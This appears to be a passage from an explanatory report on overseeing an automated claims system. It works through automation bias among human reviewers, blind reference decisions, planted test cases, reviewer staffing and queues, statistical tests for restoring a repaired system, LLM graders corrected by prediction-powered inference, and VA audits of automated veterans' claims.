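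Following a model's wrong answer does harm only if the reviewer would otherwise have decided correctly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Yet on the questions the model got wrong, they did no worse than people without help, probably because those questions were hard for everyone.

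### When reviewers do catch errors

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies reviewed found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their work, while many of the others used online workers, who had no stake in the result and good reason to hurry. Similarly, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. After adjustment for trust in AI, age and other differences, their odds of doing so were about 60% lower.

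Reviewers need evidence they can check, since the radiologists show that expertise alone isn't enough. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for a Los Angeles court that decides debt cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. The assistant says whether a case meets each legal requirement and links every answer to highlighted passages in the files. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster at judging whether requirements were met. They caught most of its mistakes but followed some that unaided students avoided.

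The amount of reading may explain why the law students saved time and the workers who labelled quotes did not. A debt case has about 55 pages, and the assistant found the relevant ones, while a quote takes only a few seconds to read. If that is the reason, most of the saving comes from seeing the relevant passages, and the insurer could show reviewers those passages without the system's verdict. Worledge and colleagues didn't test the effects of the passages and the verdict separately.

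In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples unaided, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion exceeded 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. Deciding first may have limited the bias, but the 7% can't be compared with the radiologists' figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

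Some errors are also easier to see than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count. The insurer's errors are more like the second kind, because a refusal based on a misread letter looks consistent until someone reads the original and compares it with the policy.

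Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other workers, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly differed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. Workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The insurer should therefore make overturning an answer no more work than confirming it, for example by asking for a short reason in both cases.

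### Blind decisions, second reviewers and planted cases

The insurer can do both jobs with one queue by handling a random part of it more carefully:

1. As claims arrive, software picks 300 of the month's 2,000 at random.
2. A reviewer decides each of these without seeing the system's answer, and the software locks the decision.
3. A second reviewer decides the same claim without seeing either answer.
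4. If the two disagree, a senior reviewer decides, again without seeing the system's answer.
5. The result becomes the reference decision, and only then does anyone compare it with the system's.

If the first reviewer approves a claim, the insurer can pay it immediately and finish the other review steps later. The insurer should wait for the second reviewer before refusing a claim.

If the selection rule covers only claims that the system proposes to refuse, every reviewer will know the system's answer even if the screen doesn't show it. To hide the answer, the insurer would have to mix in some proposed approvals. Reviewers also shouldn't work from the system's translation of a letter, because it may contain the misreading they are supposed to catch.

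For the other 1,700 claims, the insurer could show reviewers the system's answer to save time. If that made them 26% faster, as in the court experiment, it would save about 73 hours a month. But the system gets about 340 of these claims wrong. If reviewers followed a quarter of the wrong answers they would otherwise have caught, 85 more customers would get a wrong decision. The insurer would save less than an hour for each additional error, and the whole review takes only 50 minutes for each error it prevents. So the insurer should hide the answer here too, at least until it has repaired the system.

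Operators that do show answers can reduce the bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice on three. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Operators can also hide only the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm overall but more false negatives, in which clinicians missed something. An insurer that tried it would need to check for wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals.

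The share of claims on which two reviewers agree can be misleading. Two people who each refuse 5% of claims, but never the same ones, agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the insurer's two reviewers agree on 270 of the 300 claims, and each refuses 10%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, which is only moderate. Worledge and colleagues had a similar result when law students rechecked past cases against written guidelines. On one requirement, two students agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. The researchers added a third student and used the majority decision for every requirement.

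Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the reviewers decided independently. In Schroeder and colleagues' baseline group, the five people unanimously chose 8% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. When the interface highlighted those labels in advance, the figure was 38%. The insurer could easily mistake such agreement for reliability.

Independent reviewers can still make the same mistake, so the insurer should also plant cases with known answers in the queue. It can take claims that a senior reviewer has already settled, change the names and dates, and make sure the software sends no letters about them. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist but not which ones. Schroeder and colleagues put two check questions among each worker's 20 quotes, and workers failed 11.6% of them. Nearly everyone agreed on the answers to those questions, so they tested basic attention. The insurer needs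 harder cases, including letters that the system misread.

If reviewers get nine of a month's 60 planted cases wrong, their error rate on such cases is probably between about 8% and 26%. That estimate is precise enough to judge the team, but judging an individual who saw only 20 of the cases takes several months of results.

| Task | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 2,000 | 10 | 333 |
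| Second decision on the random sample | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Settling disagreements | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Planted cases | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 403 |

The additional checks increase the work by about a fifth. An insurer that cut them to save staff time would have no way of knowing whether the other 333 hours of work were useful.

### Reviewers and queues

A full-time reviewer is paid for about 160 hours a month, but holidays, illness, training and meetings take up some of that time. If 130 of those hours are productive, the insurer needs about two and a half reviewers for the foreign-language claims instead of two, and about 26 for all scanned claims instead of 21. The checks raise the number for foreign-language claims to just over three.

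If more claims arrive than reviewers can decide, the queue grows every month:

backlog = (claims arriving each month − claims decided each month) × months

wait for a new claim = backlog / claims decided each month

The table leaves out the additional checks.

| Reviewers | Claims decided a month | Backlog after three months | Wait for a new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 3,660 | 4.7 months |
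| 2 | 1,560 | 1,320 | 25 days |
| 3 | 2,340 | None | A few days at most |

If the team hired a third reviewer after three months, it could decide 340 more claims a month than arrive, and would need almost four months to clear the backlog of 1,320. Even a team with enough capacity on average will have queues in busy weeks, and these get much longer as reviewers have less spare time. In the simplest mathematical model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, an average of about three claims are waiting when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and about 18 when busy 95% of the time.

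Delay also creates more work, because people who are waiting call, complain and submit their claims again. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines this problem in Missouri, where applicants for food benefits had to complete a phone interview. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview, and a court ruled that the congestion violated applicants' right to due process. Erlang-A, a standard staffing formula, assumes that people who hang up never call back. Applicants who need food do call back, so the formula underestimates the staff needed.

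If a tenth of the insurer's backlog came back each month as duplicate claims, and each took as long to review as a new one, the backlog with two reviewers would be about 9,400 after a year instead of 5,280. The insurer can reduce this extra work by telling customers when to expect a decision and merging duplicates before they reach a reviewer. Daw and colleagues likewise conclude that Missouri could achieve the same improvement with fewer new staff if it also changed the service, for example by shortening calls.

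The delay affects people whom the system would have treated correctly. After three months with two reviewers, all 2,000 people who submit a foreign-language claim wait 25 days so that the insurer can avoid errors on 400 of them. This may be worthwhile for small reimbursements, but it isn't for someone who needs approval for an operation next week.

The insurer should therefore rank claims by the harm that waiting causes. When reviews take different amounts of time, reviewers reduce total harm fastest by ordering claims by

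priority = harm from each day of delay / minutes needed for the review

Suppose the insurer scores a day's delay at 100 for an urgent operation, 10 for a large bill the customer has already paid and 1 for a small one. If the reviews take 20, 10 and 5 minutes, dividing each score by its review time gives priorities of 5, 1 and 0.2. The insurer also needs a maximum wait, or the small claims may never be reviewed. It must finish the 300 randomly chosen claims whatever their priority. Otherwise, its reference decisions will mostly cover urgent claims, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

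The insurer could set a target date for each claim and have a supervisor who knows which reviewer reads which language assign the claims. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach from a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Giving cases a suggested completion date increased the share that analysts finished on time by about four percentage points. Having an algorithm rather than managers assign cases reduced that share by five points.

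### The look-back

While reviewers handle new claims, other staff look for customers the system has already harmed. They first need to know when the fault began. The version history may suggest a date, which they can check by sampling 50 old foreign-language claims from a given month. They should find about ten errors if the fault was present that month and almost none if it wasn't. Each sample takes about eight hours to check.

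Suppose the fault is a year old. The selection rule picks out 24,000 past claims with about 4,800 errors, and reviewing them all would take 4,000 hours, or about 31 months of one reviewer's time. The order therefore matters. If the system refused a quarter of these claims, and most of its errors were wrong refusals, the figures might look like this:

| Past decisions | Claims | Errors | Hours | Time per error |
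|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| Approvals | 18,000 | 600 | 3,000 | 5 hours |

Staff should review the refusals first, starting with customers who can still benefit most, such as people who put off treatment, borrowed money or are about to miss an appeal deadline. A random sample of the approvals may be enough to show whether a full review is worthwhile. Many errors in the approvals will be overpayments, which the insurer may decide not to recover.

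The insurer shouldn't wait for customers to complain. In the Los Angeles court, defendants respond to only 6% of debt cases. Worledge and colleagues had three law students independently recheck each of 188 cases that the court had decided in the creditor's favour. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment and another 10% should have led to a smaller one. People had made all these decisions, but the method would work just as well for automated ones. The students averaged 14 minutes per case, so ten minutes per old claim may not be enough for the insurer's review.

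Look-back staff are also open to automation bias, so they should see the customer's documents before they see the old decision. They have to apply the policy terms from the time of that decision, which may be hard to find. Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that most US health plans can show that somebody looked at a decision, but far fewer can show the exact data and rules behind it. Her article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and cites no survey to support this. Still, the insurer's first replay shows how the problem could arise, because it depended on saved inputs and settings. If the insurer can't reconstruct a refusal, it should decide the claim again from the original documents and give the customer the benefit of any doubt its own records have created.

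The insurer could also pay all 6,000 refused claims, including the 1,800 it had rightly refused. If an hour of review costs $60, reviewing the claims individually costs $60,000, so paying them all is cheaper only if those 1,800 claims average less than about $33. Individual review would also keep customers waiting for months, which is a reason to set the limit for automatic payment somewhat above that figure.

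Bulk correction works best when the record alone proves the error. Michigan came close to this when it reversed fraud findings that were based on averaged wages. Individual review is better when the right answer depends on the contents of a letter, and it is essential if a correction would leave the customer worse off. An insurer can also combine the two by immediately stopping debt collection, extending appeal deadlines and notifying all 6,000 customers, then deciding the claims one by one.

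### The criticism that review is only a signature

Critics argue that human reviewers often approve decisions without exercising any judgement. Knight describes reviewers at large insurers who examine the most complex cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch. Better evidence comes from the court in Los Angeles, where staff attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a case, or about four seconds per page, to check more than a dozen requirements. The court rejected none of the requests in a random sample of 92, although Worledge and colleagues found serious defects in six. In Michigan, the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which an investigator had been involved.

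The experiments on automation bias also support the criticism, because they show that even trained people follow wrong answers. But they also show that the effect depends on the conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the effect's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, all of which an operator can change.

*Time and information.* The law students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist of requirements. They correctly rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects without the assistant, and 82% with it. Only 11 of the cases they reviewed had such defects, and students in an experiment aren't under the same pressures as court staff. Still, a court rejected none of the six, and the contrast suggests that the four minutes were a large part of the problem.

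Reviewers need the authority to overturn an answer without asking a manager or falling behind on a quota. Arizona law now requires something similar for certain health insurance denials. According to Knight, a medical director must review each one individually and use independent judgement. But such a rule doesn't show whether the director did so.

The insurer can test whether reviewers defer to the system by showing them its answer on one random set of claims and hiding it on another. If they don't defer, they should disagree with the system about equally often in both sets. Suppose they disagree with 20% of its decisions when they can't see its answer, but overturn only 8% when they can. They are then probably accepting more than half of the wrong answers they see. To confirm this, the insurer can attach wrong answers to claims it has already settled and count how often reviewers approve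 them.

The insurer should also record how long reviewers spend on each claim, whether they opened the original letter, and how often a manager reverses their decisions. A low overturn rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the system has improved. But if reviewers also approve most of the planted errors, the insurer should treat that month's claims as unreviewed and add them to the look-back.

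## Testing the repaired system on the category

Once the engineers believe they have repaired the system, the insurer tests it in shadow on a sample of foreign-language claims. The value of the test depends on which claims are in the sample, how low an error rate the insurer demands and how many claims it checks.

### Drawing fresh cases

The insurer can't test the system on the claims that engineers used to find or repair the fault. Suppose the engineers studied 400 failed claims, found that the system misread certain abbreviations, and added a list of them to its instructions. The system now gets all 400 claims right. But new letters will contain abbreviations that aren't on the list. If these cause a quarter as many errors as before, the system will still get 5% of foreign-language claims wrong.

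A fair test could work like this:

1. Engineers freeze the repaired version, including its instructions and settings.
2. Software picks claims at random from those that arrive after the freeze and match the selection rule.
3. The system decides each claim once, as it would in normal use.
4. Reviewers produce the reference decisions without seeing the system's answers.
5. Someone outside the repair team compares the two, and the engineers see the results only when the test is over.

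Claims from before the freeze may have influenced the repair even if no engineer read them. For example, the team may have tried several versions on them and kept the best. After the test, the engineers can also study the new claims, but the insurer will then need different ones for the next test.

The insurer should also run the old version on the test claims. It should get about 30 of 149 wrong, because its error rate was 20%. If it gets only five wrong, the sample is easier than the claims that caused the trouble, and a good result for the new version is weak evidence that the repair worked.

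The hospital where the first error occurred needs a separate sample, because a random sample of 149 foreign-language claims would include only about 15 from there. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), an audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), also used separate samples. It covers a rule-based system that grants death benefits to veterans' survivors, often without human involvement. Early checks had suggested that errors were more common when high blood pressure contributed to the death, so the auditors sampled 80 of about 1,000 such decisions and 80 of about 7,500 others.

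With unequal samples like these, the overall error rate is not the simple average. Each group counts in proportion to its real size:

overall error rate = Σ (group's share of all cases × error rate in the group's sample)

If the hospital's claims were 10% of the total, and the insurer found errors in 4% of them and 1% of the rest, the overall error rate would be 10% × 4% + 90% × 1% = 1.3%. The insurer should still report the 4% separately. VA complained that the audit didn't show how the two groups compared, which would have helped VA improve the system.

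### Setting the restoration bar

The insurer has to define an error before it sets an acceptable error rate. In the death benefits audit, VA OIG found that nearly all of about 8,100 decisions or notification letters had a legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete list of the evidence. But the evidence supported most of the grants, and the auditors estimated that at least 2% had a wrong payment. The same system could therefore have an error rate close to 100% or in the single digits, depending on what counts as an error. VA's checklist for automated decisions mostly covered whether the system had read the data and applied its rules correctly, so it could miss the defective letters. The insurer should decide in advance whether a correct refusal with the wrong explanation counts as an error.

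The insurer can base the system's maximum acceptable error rate on that of the people who would otherwise do the work, scoring each first reviewer's blind decision against the final reference decision. If reviewers got 15 of 300 claims wrong, the limit would be 5%, though the true human error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The comparison also ignores how the errors are distributed. A system can repeat the same mistake, while different reviewers tend to make different ones. A 5% error rate means 100 errors a month, and if they all affected the original hospital, half of its 200 claims would be decided wrongly.

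The insurer could instead require the system to match the 0.5% error rate it has elsewhere. That would treat customers with foreign letters like everyone else, but it is hard to prove that the system meets this standard. The test has to show that the error rate is below 0.5%, so a system with a rate of exactly 0.5% could pass only by luck.

The bar can also come from the cost of mistakes. Automation is cheaper overall when

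system's error rate < reviewers' error rate + cost of a review / cost of an error

A ten-minute review costs $10 at $60 an hour. If an error costs $500, including the harm to the customer and the work of correcting the error, the last term is 2%. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the formula allows a system error rate of up to 7%. The insurer has good reason to be stricter, because it keeps the savings while customers bear most of the harm. If it treats its reviewers as perfect, the formula gives the 2% bar used in the example.

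Some errors also cost more than others. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $1,000 and a wrong approval costs $200. A system with 1.5% wrong refusals and 0.5% wrong approvals costs $16 per claim in errors, more than the $10 review. A system with the two rates reversed costs $8. Both systems have a 2% error rate, but only the second is worth using. An insurer whose costs are this unequal should set a separate limit on the rate of wrong refusals.

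| Basis for the bar | Bar | Claims needed if none may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' error rate | 5% | 59 |
| Cost of a review and of an error | 2% | 149 |
| System's error rate on other claims | 0.5% | 598 |

The insurer could return the category to automation at 2% and keep 0.5% as a later target. It should choose the threshold before anyone sees a test result.

### How many claims to test

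The sample sizes in the table follow from a short calculation. Suppose the system's true error rate is exactly at the bar, so it doesn't deserve to pass. It gets each claim right with probability 1 − bar, and n claims in a row with probability (1 − bar)ⁿ. To keep the risk of a false pass at 5% or less, the insurer needs

(1 − bar)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − bar)

For a 2% bar, this is −2.996 / −0.0202 = 148.3, so the insurer needs 149 claims without an error. It should keep to this number even though the category has only 2,000 claims a month, because the test is about future claims.

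A single error fails this test, even though a system that meets the bar will make one occasionally. To allow up to k errors, the insurer needs enough claims that a system at the bar would make k or fewer only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × barⁱ × (1 − bar)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i claims from n. The table shows how often systems with different true error rates would pass.

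| Errors allowed | Claims | True rate 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 86% | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 236 | 98% | 67% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 | 313 | Over 99% | 79% | 39% | 5% |
| 5 | 523 | Over 99% | 95% | 58% | 5% |

All four tests protect customers equally well against a system whose error rate is at the 2% limit. But the smallest test rejects a system with a 0.5% error rate more than half the time, while the 313-claim test rejects it only 21% of the time.

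The larger test is probably worth the effort. Reviewers already decide every claim once, so testing a claim adds about 12 minutes, for a second decision and a share of the time spent settling disagreements. Going from 149 to 313 claims adds about 33 hours. If the true rate is 0.5% and a failed test means another month of review at 333 hours, the larger test's higher chance of passing saves about 107 hours on average.

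When a test has a 5% risk of passing a bad system, the share of passing systems that are bad can be much higher than 5%. Suppose one repair in five brings the error rate down to 0.5% and the others leave it at 2%. Of 100 repaired systems, about nine good ones and four bad ones would pass the 149-claim test, so about 30% of those that pass would be bad. With the 313-claim test, about 20% would be.

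The insurer also has to use the upper end of the confidence interval when it decides whether to restart the system. In the death benefits audit, VA OIG found wrong payments in nine of the 160 decisions. It estimated 418 wrong payments among about 8,100 decisions, with a 90% interval from 124 to 713, or about 1.5% to 9%. The auditors reported "at least 2 percent" to avoid overstating the problem. An operator that wants to restart a system should instead avoid understating it. Because this system's error rate could be as high as 9%, it would fall far short of meeting a 2% limit.

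### Stopping early

If the repair has failed badly, the insurer shouldn't need 313 claims to find out. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The insurer chooses a good error rate, here 0.5%, and a bad one, here 2%. It then keeps a ratio, which starts at 1 and is updated after each claim, comparing how well the two rates explain the results so far.

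- For a correct decision, multiply it by 0.995 / 0.98, or about 1.015.
- For an error, multiply it by 0.005 / 0.02, or a quarter.

The system passes when the ratio reaches 20 and fails when it falls to 1/5. The upper threshold keeps the risk of passing a 2% system at or below 1/20, and the lower threshold keeps the risk of failing a 0.5% system at or below 1/5. Wald's formulas give thresholds slightly closer together, 16 and 0.21, but these control the risks only approximately.

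| Errors so far | Pass at claim number | Fail if the latest error comes by claim number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | – |
| 1 | 290 | – |
| 2 | 382 | 78 |
| 3 | 475 | 170 |

An unrepaired system with a 20% error rate would usually fail after about ten claims. A system at 2% would take about 150 claims on average, and one at 0.5% about 300. The system at 0.5% would pass about 88% of the time. A fixed test that gives it about the same chance of passing needs 386 claims, so this test is moderately shorter for good systems. It can take longer than a fixed test for a system with an error rate between 0.5% and 2%. The insurer should set a maximum in advance, such as 600 claims, and fail any system that reaches it without passing.

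Wald's test accounts for repeated looks at the results, but an ordinary test doesn't. Suppose the insurer plans to check 149 claims, finds an error, extends the test to 236, finds another and extends it to 313. Each step looks like a valid test from the table above, but together they give a system whose error rate is exactly at the bar a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### How a test can mislead

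**Repeated attempts.** Engineers may change the system and try again each time it fails. If its true error rate stays at 2%, five independent attempts at 5% risk give it a chance of at least one false pass of

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

The risk of passing by luck is greatest when the system's error rate is just above the limit. A system with a 5% error rate would pass at least one of five 149-claim tests only about 0.2% of the time. The insurer can limit the total risk by allowing a 1% risk on each of five attempts, which requires 228 claims without an error each time. It should also record every attempt and ask what the engineers changed, since a retest without a real repair gives the same system another chance to pass by luck. Repeating the test on the same claims is worse, because engineers can correct exactly the cases that failed.

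**Mistakes by reviewers.** If 2% of the reference decisions are wrong, a perfect system will appear to have a 2% error rate and will pass the 149-claim test only about 5% of the time. A second reviewer helps but may not be enough. If both reviewers and the senior reviewer who settles their disagreements are each independently wrong on 5% of claims, about 0.7% of the reference decisions will still be wrong, and a perfect system will pass only about a third of the time.

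A senior reviewer should reread every claim on which the system and the reference decision differ, with the two answers unlabeled and in random order. This identifies correct system decisions that were counted as errors, but it won't reveal claims on which the reviewers and the system made the same mistake, so the insurer should also have a random sample of the agreements reread. If reviewers overlook half of the system's errors, a true error rate of 2% will look like 1%, and the insurer will need 299 error-free claims instead of 149.

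**Synthetic cases.** An insurer that can't wait for new claims may create some by translating ordinary letters, but these could be too easy. Suppose the repaired system gets 0.5% of typed letters wrong but 10% of handwritten ones, and a fifth of real foreign letters are handwritten. Its real error rate is 80% × 0.5% + 20% × 10% = 2.4%, which is above the bar. But it would pass the 313-claim test 79% of the time if all the translations were typed.

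Synthetic claims are still useful for finding faults, especially rare ones, because a failure on a realistic letter can reveal a fault even if the letter is invented. The insurer can also test the old version on them. If it gets far fewer than 20% of the synthetic claims wrong, they lack whatever made the real claims difficult. Even if the error rates match, the synthetic claims may not contain the difficulties that remain after the repair, so the insurer should base its decision on real claims.

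**Damage outside the category.** A repair can also make the system worse at other claims. Reducing the error rate on foreign-language claims from 20% to 2% prevents 360 errors a month. If the same change raised the error rate on the other 98,000 claims from 0.5% to 0.9%, it would add 392.

Separate random samples for the two versions would each need about 6,800 claims to detect such a rise four times out of five. Running both versions on the same claims and checking only the decisions that changed takes much less reviewing. Suppose the repaired version changes 1,200 decisions outside the category. Reviewers check a random 150 of these and find that the new answer is worse in 90 and better in 60. The repair then adds roughly 1,200 × (90 − 60) / 150 = 240 errors a month, with a plausible range of about 50 to 430. This check takes the reviewers only 25 hours. The insurer can avoid the added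 errors by using the repaired version only for foreign-language claims, but it must then maintain two versions.

### Automated graders

The insurer could also have a language model grade the system's decisions. This costs far less than human review, but the grader makes mistakes too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on such grades, because doing so inflated the number of false findings in the paper's simulations. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the grader and people agreed almost perfectly. High agreement therefore doesn't justify treating the model's grades as if people had given them.

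Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct the grader's bias. Suppose reviewers produce reference decisions for 300 of the month's 2,000 claims, and the grader assesses all of them. The estimate is

error rate found by people + λ × (grader's error rate on the other 1,700 claims − grader's error rate on the 300)

In the original method, λ is 1. If people find errors in 1.7% of the 300 claims, and the grader flags errors in 4.7% of the 300 and 5% of the other 1,700, the estimate is 1.7% + (5% − 4.7%) = 2%. The grader flags too many errors in both groups, so the subtraction cancels the bias. The remaining 0.3 percentage points are evidence that the 1,700 claims contain slightly more errors than the 300. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

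Medical statisticians have long used another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which researchers proposed for automated graders in 2025:

error rate = (share the grader marks wrong − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than this estimator in large samples. The paper's formulas also show how much a grader would help the insurer. The table assumes a true error rate of 1% and shows the standard error of each estimate, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true value.

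| Method | Grader detects 80% of errors, with 4% false alarms | Grader detects 90% of errors, with 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 0.57 points | 0.57 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.66 points | 0.59 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.27 points | 0.53 points |
| PPI++, best λ | 0.54 points | 0.41 points |

The weaker grader matches human labels on about 96% of claims, yet using it with λ = 1 more than doubles the standard error. When errors are rare, most of the claims it marks as wrong are false alarms, which add more noise than information. Using the better grader with PPI++ reduces the standard error almost as much as doubling the number of human labels would.

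These results fit a rule of thumb in Arawjo's paper, which is to use a grader only if the squared correlation between its labels and people's is at least 0.4. The paper calls a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. The weaker grader scores 0.13 and the better one 0.58. The insurer would have to estimate its grader's score from 300 claims with only about three errors, so it could easily misjudge the grader. It could also choose a poor λ for the same reason. Arawjo developed a more stable way to set λ and refuses to calculate any statistics from fewer than 15 human labels, partly because Eyre and Madras (2025) found that the method performs poorly with very few labels.

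Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for exactly the insurer's question, whether an error rate is below a fixed bar. They use human labels to estimate the grader's detection and false-alarm rates, then convert the bar into the share of decisions the grader should mark as wrong:

converted bar = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × bar

For the weaker grader, the threshold starts at 4% + 76% × 2% = 5.5%. The test then lowers it to allow for chance and for errors in the two estimated rates. If the insurer estimated the false-alarm rate from 300 correct decisions and the detection rate from 40 known failures, the threshold would be about 3.5%. The grader marks 4% of a perfect system's decisions as wrong, so a perfect system would pass only about a third of the time. It would always pass a test that used only the 300 human labels, provided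 the labels were correct.

The main comparison by Feng and colleagues uses a bar of 25%, where errors are common enough for a grader to help more. They also find that testing on human labels alone works better in some conditions, such as when the bar is low and the grader raises many false alarms. The grader's detection rate is also hard to estimate, because a well-repaired system leaves few errors to learn from. The insurer can use the old version's failures, but the grader may be better at recognising those than the errors that remain.

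The insurer must also choose the human-labelled claims at random, because most of these methods assume that nobody used earlier results to choose what to label. Sending people the claims that look most doubtful would break that assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that allow such choices if the calculation takes them into account. With a 2% bar and 300 human labels available, the insurer should base the pass or fail decision on the human labels and use a grader to look for suspicious claims.

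### The audit of veterans' blood pressure claims

In December 2021, VA began using software to help with disability claims for high blood pressure. The software pulled blood pressure readings and medications from a veteran's records into a summary sheet. An employee called a rater then decided the claim, and was supposed to check the other records too.

VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined two random samples of 30 claims, one from the 97 completed by May 2022 and one from the 86 completed between June and September. Each sample contained eight wrong decisions, so 16 of the 60 claims (27%) were decided wrongly. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 39%. For the 183 claims themselves, it narrows to about 19% to 37% because the auditors checked a third of them. The samples were large enough to show that the process was failing, but would have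 been too small to approve it, because even 60 claims without an error are consistent with an error rate of almost 5%.

The second sample also tested a repair. VA officials said they had changed the software and encouraged the auditors to look at claims with the revised sheet. The auditors found faults in 17 of the 30 newer sheets, compared with 11 of the 30 older ones. One sheet listed a blood pressure reading from 1902, before the veteran was born, and presented oxygen levels as blood pressure. The difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the sheets had become worse, but it also doesn't support the claim that they had improved.

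VA's own reviewers had checked the sheets for 167 of the 183 claims and reported 100% accuracy. That result would pass the insurer's 2% test, which requires only 149 sheets without an error. A contractor later checked 37 sheets and found errors on every one. A VA official suggested that the internal reviewers had lacked expertise in automation. Checking more sheets would not have helped if the reviewers couldn't recognise the errors.

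Faulty sheets were not the main cause of the wrong decisions, according to VA OIG. An official had told raters that a single blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, but VA's manual required three readings in a medical examination. VA's national quality staff later checked 35 claims decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correction. The correct standard was also in dispute. VA's lawyers saw little legal risk in relying on one reading, but according to a medical opinion, one was not enough. The 27% is therefore the error rate of raters using the software under unclear guidance, and a better summary sheet alone might not have reduced it much.

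VA disputed that the audit reflected the finished system. Its press secretary told Fox News that the claims came from the prototype stage and that VA had "dramatically improved the automation process" since then. VA also told the auditors that the software had no direct causal link to the accuracy of decisions.

That argument returned in 2026, after VA had extended the software to many more conditions. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reported employees' complaints that the tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. KSL published the investigation, which came from The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. It found that recorded errors in collecting evidence rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in 2026. The share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back after a veteran's appeal rose from about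 23% to 35%.

VA replied that there was no evidence the tool was causing errors. It said reviewers found more errors because appealed denials reaching them had quadrupled since 2020. That could account for most of the fivefold rise in errors, but it doesn't explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of the denials. A lawyer for veterans told The Beam there could be "no doubt" that the tool contributed.

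The published figures can't answer the question, because they don't separate the tool's errors from people's. The errors are also found only when a veteran appeals, and the mix of appeals may have changed over five years. VA's own accuracy measure was close to 94% in April 2026, just below the 96% target but the highest in two years. It comes from a sample that includes approvals as well as denials, so overall accuracy could improve while denials became less accurate. The measure also doesn't show how claims handled with the tool compare with similar claims handled without it.

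At a House hearing in July 2026, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for "solid, reliable, ground-truth data", according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. VA could get such data by randomly giving raters the summary for some claims and withholding it for others, then having reviewers who don't know which claims had summaries check the decisions. The tool was handling 50,000 claims a month by April 2026, and about 1,200 claims in each group would give VA an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 6% to 9%.

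## Returning decisions to automation in stages

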